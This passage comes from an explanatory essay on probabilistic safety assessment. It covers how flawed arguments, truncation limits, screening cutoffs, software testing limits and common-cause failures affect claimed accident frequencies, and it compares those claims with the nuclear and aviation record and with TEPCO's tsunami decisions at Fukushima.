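All of these calculations assume that the frequency estimates are honest and competent descriptions of the evidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

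A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. In their example that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so they give it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they also assume that if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,000:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = about 10⁻⁶

The total is 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term, so a stronger result from the same argument would barely lower it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses whether courts can assess the dangers of physics experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for such a number had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, with the same consequences, the total would still be 10⁻⁶. The second term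 remains even when an argument concludes that an event is impossible, because that argument may also be wrong, as the Buncefield explosion showed for petrol vapour.

Error rates in other fields suggest that one in 1,000 is a plausible estimate of how often careful arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which about 6 in 100,000 had been retracted. By the study's estimate, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions follow honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. These fields differ considerably from reactor safety, where reviewers check each other's calculations for years, but it is hard to believe that risk analysts are a million times more reliable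 than doctors and nurses.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. The probability that the argument is sound is the product of the probabilities for the three parts. With invented values of 0.999 for the theory, 0.99 for the model and 0.999 for the calculation, the product is 0.988, so the argument has a 1.2 per cent chance of being flawed. The total probability of the catastrophe rises to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

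Ord and colleagues argue that there is almost no room below one in a billion, so nearly any alternative value will be higher. This is their answer to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean the event is less likely than the report estimates. It seems right, but it establishes only that the correction is upward. The size of the correction depends on P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to justify. If it were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, the total would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. For a familiar machine, years of operation put some limit on this probability, because a pump that has run safely for decades does not become dangerous when someone finds an error in its reliability report. An experiment or technology without a record has no comparable evidence to limit it.

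Another objection is that no risk could ever be shown to be small, because every argument might be flawed. The answer is to find a second argument that is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term of the formula falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also undermine the second, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the term falls only to about 10⁻⁷.

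With a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, a single calculated frequency of 10⁻⁹ may be little better than one of 10⁻⁷ as a reason for dropping an event. Similarly, the ONR refuses to accept failure rates much below 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ for reactor vessels, which stops an owner from gaining credit for precision that the evidence cannot support.

### Small failure combinations inside the model

Analysts also use a cutoff after screening, when they calculate the results of a PRA. A fault tree is a diagram of how failures of parts combine to disable a system. Software uses it to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would disable the system. In a system with two pumps, "pump A fails and pump B fails" is one cut set, and "the shared power supply fails" is another. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the probability of a cut set as the product of the probabilities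 of its failures. Adding the probabilities of all the cut sets approximates the probability that the system fails. This sum is easy to calculate but can be too high because it counts overlaps more than once.

A model of a whole nuclear plant can contain tens of thousands of basic failures, which can combine in far more ways than any computer can list. The software therefore discards combinations whose probability or frequency falls below a set truncation limit. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), one widely used program can still produce hundreds of thousands of these combinations, called cut sets. It can abandon a combination before completing it because each added failure multiplies the combination's probability or frequency by a number below one. In models that also represent the timing of failures and repairs, this value is not a simple product, so the program needs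 a pessimistic estimate of each unfinished combination before it can safely abandon it.

Dezfuli (1984) described the truncation limit as "subjectively selected by the analyst", but it is less arbitrary than a screening cutoff because the analyst can check it. The analyst lowers the limit by a factor of ten and reruns the model, repeating this until the total changes little, commonly by less than 5 per cent in the last step. These invented results for the plant illustrate the method.

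| Truncation limit per year | Cut sets kept | Core damage frequency per year | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 40 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| 10⁻⁹ | 300 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁶ | +31% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,100 | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ | +12% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 7,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ | +4% |
| 10⁻¹² | 22,000 | 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ | +1% |

The analyst could stop at a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹. A cutoff of 10⁻⁸ would have left out a third of the risk, even though it is less than a hundredth of the total, which was above 10⁻⁶. As with the 200 events, many small contributions add up, here across thousands of cut sets.

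Analysts often set the cutoff far below the probability they are estimating. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) used a cutoff of 10⁻¹² for a system that shuts down a reactor and found a failure probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. Even 100,000 discarded combinations of events, each just below the cutoff, would have added less than 3 per cent to that figure.

Even when the total risk is stable, truncation can make a PRA unreliable for ranking equipment or deciding whether a part can be taken out of service. Suppose a valve fails one time in 10,000 and appears in 300 cut sets, each with a frequency of 10⁻¹² per year. Together they add only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year to the total, so a limit of 10⁻¹¹ removes them all and the model still passes the convergence check. When the valve is taken out for repair, its failure is certain, and each of those cut sets becomes 10,000 times more frequent.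 They then contribute 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, more than the rest of the plant's risk, but the truncated model's estimate doesn't change. In *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, Čepin (2005) proposed stricter limits than existing guidance required. In *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, he reports examples in which his method cut errors in such importance rankings by more than a factor of ten.

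The convergence check works because the discarded combinations are still in the model, so the analyst can recover them by lowering the truncation limit. This cannot recover events that analysts screened out at the start, since the model does not include them.

### Remedies and their limits

A cap on the sum of everything dropped is the most direct protection against the adding problem. The analysts would record an upper estimate for each dropped event and stop dropping events when the sum reached, say, 10 per cent of the reported total. At the invented plant, the cap would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The analysts could drop ten of the 200 events, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, and would have to include the other 190 in some form. The aircraft crash, at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, would exceed the cap by itself unless they could show that some crashes leave the core intact.

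Existing rules come close to requiring this. A US Department of Energy standard in the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey permits screening out an event only if including it would not change the picture of the significant accidents. An analyst who tests one event at a time could truthfully make that claim for each of 200 events, even if including all of them would change the picture. A cap on the total would prevent this, but it would require a rough estimate for every dropped event and could not count events that nobody had listed.

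Fixed grouping rules deal with the problem of splitting one event into several rarer ones. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a guide issued in March 2026, has designers choose their grouping strategy before they search for initiating events. They can group events if the plant would respond similarly or need the same safety systems. The eight causes of the flooded pump room would then form one group with a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁶, and that total would be the same if the hydrologist had divided the causes differently. Designers then assign accident sequences to licensing categories, and at that stage "no event sequences should be eliminated".

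That protection doesn't cover initiating events that designers have already screened out, because those events produce no sequences to assign. The guide allows this screening if the designers give a technical basis that accounts for uncertainty. Designers also choose the strategy themselves, so two teams could draw the groups differently. If the groups are very broad and designers treat every flood in a group as though it were the worst one, they may overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it, and spend money in the wrong place.

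When analysts know little about an event, they can use a bounding estimate. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, requires such an estimate to bound both the likelihood of the event and its outcome. For a fire, the analyst might take the highest plausible frequency and assume that the sprinklers do nothing and everything in the room is destroyed. If only one of the two is bounding, the guide calls the estimate "conservative" and ranks it lower. The guide also rejects the argument that an event can be ignored because the plant was designed to withstand it, since a proper calculation might still show a significant risk.

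A bounding estimate avoids the choice between mean and median, and analysts can include it in the reported total if the event is too large to drop. But the guide defines it by the "worst credible outcome" among the known possibilities, so analysts must still judge what is credible, a judgement that frequency estimates were supposed to replace. The guide acknowledges that nobody can say which percentile a bounding value represents without doing the full analysis. It also warns that adding pessimistic estimates for some hazards to realistic estimates for others can hide the real sources of risk.

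None of these remedies accounts for how many people an event could kill. To do that, the cutoff has to fall as the consequences rise. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a guideline from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, that combines a frequency limit of 10⁻⁴ per year with a limit of 0.001 expected deaths per year. Below those levels there is less reason to reduce a risk or study it further. The two limits coincide for a dam failure that would kill ten people. A failure that would kill 1,000 needs a frequency below 10⁻⁶ per year to meet both, and one that would kill 100,000 needs a frequency below 10⁻⁸. In the 1/N example above, events that kill more than 100,000 people have a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ per year, so they would stay in the analysis. The Bureau treats these limits as advice and expects decision-makers to consider each dam on its merits.

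Fiely and colleagues would drop meteorites wider than 1.5 kilometres from the analysis. They calculate that such objects would affect a given plant 8 × 10⁻⁹ times a year, assuming damage out to 1,350 kilometres, but acknowledge that this may be optimistic because the effects would be worldwide. Objects of this size strike the Earth about 7 × 10⁻⁷ times a year, which is roughly 12 times the combined frequency at a given plant for all the smaller size bands. If every such impact counted as affecting the plant, these objects would dominate the meteorite risk. Dropping them makes sense for a reactor designer, who cannot do anything about them, but a government deciding whether to search for asteroids would need to keep them.

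A sliding cutoff is hard to apply in practice because the analyst has to estimate an event's consequences before dropping it, and because the permitted frequency soon becomes too low for any single argument to support. The Bureau's limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year, if extended to an event that could kill a billion people, would require a frequency below 10⁻¹² a year. Under the assumptions of Ord and colleagues, one apparently sound argument can support a probability no lower than about 10⁻⁶. To justify a lower figure, the analyst would need further arguments that do not share the same weaknesses, or a safeguard that still works if the first argument is wrong.

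## Whether such low frequencies can be demonstrated

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long run without a failure. If a machine fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a machine failing at that rate would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

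e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0 ÷ λ

For aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during that time raises the required time to about 540,000 years. The same rule applies to other claims.

| Claim | Experience needed with no failures | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand, for a system that acts only when called on | 30,000 demands | Three weeks at one test a minute |
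| 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 3 × 10⁷ hours | Five years for 2,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year |
| 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 500 years for the same fleet |
| 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years | 75 years for 400 reactors |
| 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | 3 × 10⁶ reactor-years | 7,500 years for 400 reactors |

### Testing software

Engineers can study how a valve wears out by running thousands of cheap specimens. Software fails because of mistakes that were in it from the start, not wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes.

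Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten copies.

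Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running. Slow systems are an exception. If software receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take only about 16 months.

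Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what the tester believed beforehand. If the tester starts with no view at all, then after t₀ hours without failure the chance of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure needs either a billion hours of failure-free testing or strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

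Such grounds are hard to find. A company might cite its development method, but even if the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification is better evidence, though it cannot show that the specification covers everything the program will meet in use.

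Much faster computers have since let engineers run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this moves the limit but point out that the doubt then shifts to the simulator and the program that checks the results. They also deny others' claim that they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one proposed for the UK EPR needed 10⁻⁹.

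Aviation's guidance on software avoids the problem by setting no numerical failure rate. It lists objectives for design, checking and testing that developers should meet, 71 of them for the most critical software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certifiers demanded a very low failure probability but accepted evidence that could not establish it. That criticism is fair, although setting a failure rate that nobody could check would not have protected passengers any better.

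### Cautious claims from short tests

Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have since studied how much an assessor can safely claim from a feasible amount of testing. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, builds on work by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011). The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90 per cent chance that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with them.

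Assuming less about a program's failure probability before testing means that much more testing is needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99 per cent sure that a safety program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies that belief only roughly, over three ranges, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. This target allows about two failures in 10,000 demands, a rate far higher than those that aviation or nuclear analysts claim.

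These figures also assume that the tests are independent. Successive moments in a simulated flight resemble each other, so 10,000 passes may carry much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they describe cases where a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because a perfect record may only mean that the tests were too alike.

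Poor records cause a similar error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. In their illustrative log, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many of the four were missed dangers. They find that even deliberately cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

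### Multiplying probabilities

Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety software. An owner who needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety system. Engineers usually take this approach when a probability is too low for any test to demonstrate. They test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities.

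If two channels can each shut down a reactor and each fails once in 10,000 demands, the chance that both fail is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

As with the aircraft's hydraulic pumps, this holds only if the channels fail independently. Suppose 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other as well, such as a wrong setting that the same technician entered in both. Those shared failures have a probability of

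0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

which is 100 times the first result. Adding a third channel barely helps if the shared cause disables that one too.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

The result depends almost entirely on the shared fraction, which is much harder to measure than the failure rate of a single channel. If the shared fraction is 1 per cent, a tester would need about a million demands to see one double failure, and would see about 200 single failures in the same test.

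For physical faults, engineers can make independence plausible by giving the channels separate rooms and power supplies. For software, a common approach is to have separate teams write different versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If nothing is known about independence, the rate could be anything from zero to 10⁻² per hour.

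Experiments have found that programmers working separately do not produce independent failures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on 1 per cent of the hard inputs and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, but both fail together with a probability of

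0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

even if the two teams never met. A second version still makes the system 100 times more reliable, so the method is useful. It just falls a long way short of 10⁻⁸.

Testing cannot establish whether versions fail independently when failures are very rare. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so independent versions would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate of joint failure were 10⁻⁷ per hour, there would still be about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failures in a century of testing. An engineer could easily take that result as proof of independence and claim a joint failure rate 1,000 times too low.

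### What the reactor record shows

A PRA multiplies probabilities throughout, so the best check on its results is the number of actual accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) makes this comparison, counting three core damage accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima counts separately. Plant studies for existing water-cooled reactors typically give core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per year.

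At a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the world should have had between 1 and 1.5 such accidents. If the accidents were independent, three or more would occur by chance between 8 and 19 per cent of the time, so the record does not rule out that rate. At 10⁻⁵ per year, the chance of three or more falls to between one in 2,000 and one in 6,500. The average frequency for the reactors that have run is therefore very unlikely to have been as low as 10⁻⁵.

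Large releases of radioactivity give a similar result. Sornette and colleagues take 10⁻⁵ per year as the cautious end of the predictions. That rate implies 0.1 to 0.15 releases so far, but Chernobyl and Fukushima each had one. The chance of two or more would be about 1 per cent or less. This result depends heavily on Chernobyl, whose reactor was very different in design from the water-cooled reactors in those studies. If Chernobyl is excluded, the chance of at least one large release is 10 to 14 per cent, so the release at Fukushima alone would not be remarkable.

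Reactors worldwide had accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation by 2025, with no further core melt at a power station. Three accidents in that time give an average of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95 per cent range from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. The average also depends on which accidents are counted. Fuel melted on a smaller scale at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including these four raises the average to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

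Modern plants may be much safer than that average, because owners have changed equipment and training after each major accident. The record since Fukushima is still too short to confirm this. At 95 per cent confidence, about 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt rule out only rates above 5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

#### Using smaller losses

Because three accidents are so few, Sornette and colleagues also examined a database of 99 nuclear incidents that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled from archives and press reports. Each incident had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. They plotted how often losses exceeded each size and compared the result with the curve from the *Reactor Safety Study* of the 1970s. The recorded losses followed a power law:

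chance that a loss exceeds S ∝ S⁻⁰·⁷

The exponent was 0.7, give or take 0.1, so a loss ten times larger was only about five times rarer. This exponent falls between those of the two flatter curves in the earlier example about deaths, where a cutoff removed a third or more of the expected harm. The predicted curve dropped much faster and underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

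They suggest that small errors about how accidents spread could explain the difference. In their model, an accident passes through stages. It continues to the next stage with probability β, and the added damage grows by a factor Λ each time. When Λ is above 1, large losses follow a power law with exponent

|ln β| ÷ ln Λ

The predicted curve fits β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which give an exponent of 2.2. The recorded losses fit β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which give an exponent of 0.54. With both parameters about 5 per cent higher, a loss ten times larger is 3.5 times rarer instead of about 140 times rarer. But 0.54 lies outside the directly measured range, so the model illustrates sensitivity better than it explains real accidents.

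The comparison of losses has weaknesses that the count of core melts does not have. The database covers other nuclear facilities as well as power reactors, and it includes lost production and damage to the plant itself. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated only property damage outside the plant, and only for American water-cooled reactors. Most of the cost of Three Mile Island was the ruined reactor and its clean-up, so a large part of the gap between the two sets of losses may come from comparing different kinds of loss.

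The loss figures are also uncertain. Press reports probably miss many small incidents, which would make large ones look relatively more common. Sornette and colleagues partly address this by showing that the exponent stays near 0.7 when they count only losses above $30 million, though this leaves fewer events. The paper gives the period of its data as 1952 to 2009 in one place and 1957 to 2011 in another. It reports that incidents became about 70 per cent less frequent after Chernobyl, but its yearly rates imply a fall of about 40 per cent.

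Sornette and colleagues' most worrying finding is that, as safety improved, large losses remained just as common relative to small ones. That would mean incidents had become less frequent but not less severe. The evidence is weak, because an exponent estimated from 25 incidents has a standard error of about 0.14, too large to detect a moderate improvement. They also warn that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. The count of core melts is better evidence that predictions were too low, and it suggests they were off by less than a factor of 100.

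### Learning from near misses

Precursor analysis gets more information from the record by counting accidents that nearly happened. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other works, and nothing is damaged. An analyst takes what went wrong as given and uses the plant's PRA to calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too. If the second generator fails one time in 50, and operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of 20, the chance of core damage was

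1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000

The analyst adds up these chances for all the near misses in a group of plants and divides by the plants' combined years of operation. If 100 plants had 40 near misses but no accidents in ten years, and the chances added up to 0.03, the estimated core damage frequency would be 0.03 ÷ 1,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

The NRC has run a programme of this kind since 1979, after the Lewis group recommended closer study of operating experience. Its first report, in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, at least 30 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure. The programme also applies a cutoff, generally counting an event as a precursor only if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million.

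Near misses can also reveal dangers that a plant's risk study had missed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC put the chance of core damage over the preceding year at about six in 1,000, counting other faults at the plant. If each of the roughly 100 American reactors had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, the fleet would take six years to accumulate that much risk.

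However, precursor analysis does not independently check the whole PRA, because only the first part of each sequence is observed and the rest still comes from the model. For example, if dirty fuel had stopped the first generator, the second might fail one time in five instead of one in 50, and the chance of core damage would be ten times higher. The method also cannot count near misses that nobody recognised, and it provides little evidence about rare hazards such as great earthquakes, which may occur without smaller events beforehand. It can overstate today's risk if owners have since corrected the faults.

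### What a large airline fleet can check

Airliners provide a better test because manufacturers build thousands of similar aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. If those flights averaged two hours, they total about 124 million hours. The world's power reactors, of every design, have run for about 175 million hours.

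That is enough to check the original British limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. A family of aircraft at that limit would have had about 12 such failures by 2014, and one that was ten times worse would have had about 124. But fleet data cannot show whether a single failure condition meets its share of the limit, one in a billion per flight hour. Even if a particular failure had never occurred in 124 million hours, its rate could be as high as 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 24 times the target.

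This evidence arrives after passengers have started flying. Rushby and colleagues note that a new aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while its fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. They propose that certification works in steps. Careful development gives certifiers perhaps 90 per cent confidence or more that the software has no dangerous fault. With that confidence, a run of flights without failure supports a cautious prediction for about ten times as many. The test flights support a prediction for the first months of a small fleet, those months support one for the next period, and so on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops the idea into a method for introducing a new system gradually, so that few people are exposed while the evidence is weakest.

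Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, makes a calculation for new airliners much like the one that Ord and colleagues made for flawed arguments. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but 10 per cent turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² = about 10⁻³

A rate as bad as 10⁻² soon becomes implausible as the fleet flies safely, but a smaller flaw could remain hidden. With the same 10 per cent doubt, the worst flaw still consistent with n safe flights adds about 0.04 ÷ n to the risk of the next one. That is 4 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 flights and 4 × 10⁻⁸ after a million, which a busy fleet can make within a few years. By the same formula, a reactor design would need 40,000 reactor-years without an accident to bring this part of the risk to 10⁻⁶, which would take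 ten plants 4,000 years.

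## Accidents that safety analyses had judged too unlikely

Accident counts can show that predictions were too low, but seldom why. Investigators can often find out why, because they question the engineers and read the calculations that led them to leave an event out. In the cases below, analysts had set aside either the event itself or its worst effects. Only the Boeing 787 battery case involved a stated frequency that investigators could compare with what happened.

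### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres above the local reference sea level, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port about 40 kilometres to the south. The government licensed the plant on this basis between 1966 and 1972, according to the official inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2011).

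In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power companies had started the project as part of their own research, and staff from TEPCO and the industry's research institute prepared the papers for the society's committee. The method has three steps:

1. Engineers choose past tsunamis with reliable records of their height on the coast, and find an earthquake model that reproduces them.
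2. They vary the features of the earthquake within reasonable limits, simulate a tsunami each time and keep the worst result.
3. They add the tide.

The results averaged about twice the historical heights, so the society's committee decided not to add a further safety factor for the time being. But the method could produce only variations on recorded tsunamis. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, identifies the most important weakness as the fixed list of earthquake sources that owners had to use. For Fukushima, TEPCO used earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released nearly 180 times as much energy.

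In July 2000 Nobuo Shuto, who chaired the society's committee, asked whether the method was meant to guarantee that water would never reach important equipment, or whether owners should also prepare for a tsunami above the calculated height. The secretariat chose the guarantee. One of its members later told the Investigation Committee that planning for a higher tsunami would have made the calculated height less important and raised the question of how much to spend on something that would not happen. The calculated height had gone from an acceptance target to a cutoff that excluded larger tsunamis, although nobody had estimated how often a tsunami would exceed it.

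#### The probabilistic study

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the deep-sea trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima. One had killed 22,000 people farther north in 1896. The civil engineers' society could not use the warning in its method, which started from past tsunamis, because there was no record of one from that part of the trench. The society moved the question into a separate study of probabilities.

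That study used a logic tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible assumption with a weight attached. The researchers set the weights from a questionnaire sent to committee members and outside experts, counting each seismologist's answer four times. They then used the tree to calculate how often a tsunami would exceed each height. TEPCO engineers published an example in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006) and acknowledged there that a tsunami might exceed the design height.

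Reuters reported in March 2011 that, under its most pessimistic assumptions, this work gave about a 10 per cent chance of a tsunami testing or overrunning the plant's defences within 50 years. That is about 2 × 10⁻³ per year, 20 times the frequency of the flood that German plants must withstand. (The figure of once in 400 years that also circulated after the accident was for a town on a very different stretch of coast.) TEPCO says it was only checking whether a method still under development could be applied. It did not use the result to set a new design height or to show that the old one was safe enough.

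Regulators gave owners little reason to use such numbers. Their revised guide of September 2006 required plants to withstand a tsunami that could be expected to strike "very scarcely" during their operation, but the IAEA notes that nobody defined the phrase. Several people involved in the revision thought it covered any earthquake source active in roughly the past 120,000 years, the period the guide used for active faults. Owners' simulations relied on written records covering several hundred years.

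#### The calculation of 2008

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ordered owners to check existing plants against the new guide, so TEPCO had to decide what to do about the 2002 warning. An expert TEPCO consulted in February 2008 advised including an earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers moved the model of an earthquake off Sanriku, to the north, to the trench off Fukushima and calculated the resulting tsunami. The calculated water levels were 9.3 metres near Unit 2, 10.2 metres near Unit 5 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high.

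| Year | Tsunami height at the plant | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | Designed the plant for it |
| 2002 | 5.4 to 5.7 m | Civil engineers' method | Raised pump motors and made other changes |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Sanriku earthquake moved south | Asked the civil engineers to study it |
| 2008 | 8.6 to 9.2 m | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | Asked the civil engineers to study it, and surveyed sediments |
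| 2009 | 5.4 to 6.1 m | 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | Adopted it |

In June and July 2008, the engineers presented the 15.7-metre result to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who managed its nuclear equipment. They estimated that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question. TEPCO would keep using the 2002 method in the meantime, and would build defences if the society found them necessary. The society expected to answer in October 2012.

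#### TEPCO's reasons and the replies

Muto and Yoshida told the Investigation Committee that they did not believe such a tsunami would come. The government body had given no exact place or size for the earthquake, and their own engineers had simply put the Sanriku model where the resulting tsunami would do the plant the most harm. A spokesman later told Nuclear Engineering International that TEPCO had done the calculation voluntarily, "by assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models".

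According to the IAEA, international practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to increase the largest recorded magnitude and assume that an earthquake of that size could happen at the closest point to the plant. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) argue that TEPCO should have assumed a magnitude of at least 8.2. They also note that engineers apply a safety factor of 1.5 to earthquake shaking, and ask why TEPCO had no similar margin for tsunamis, which are harder to predict.

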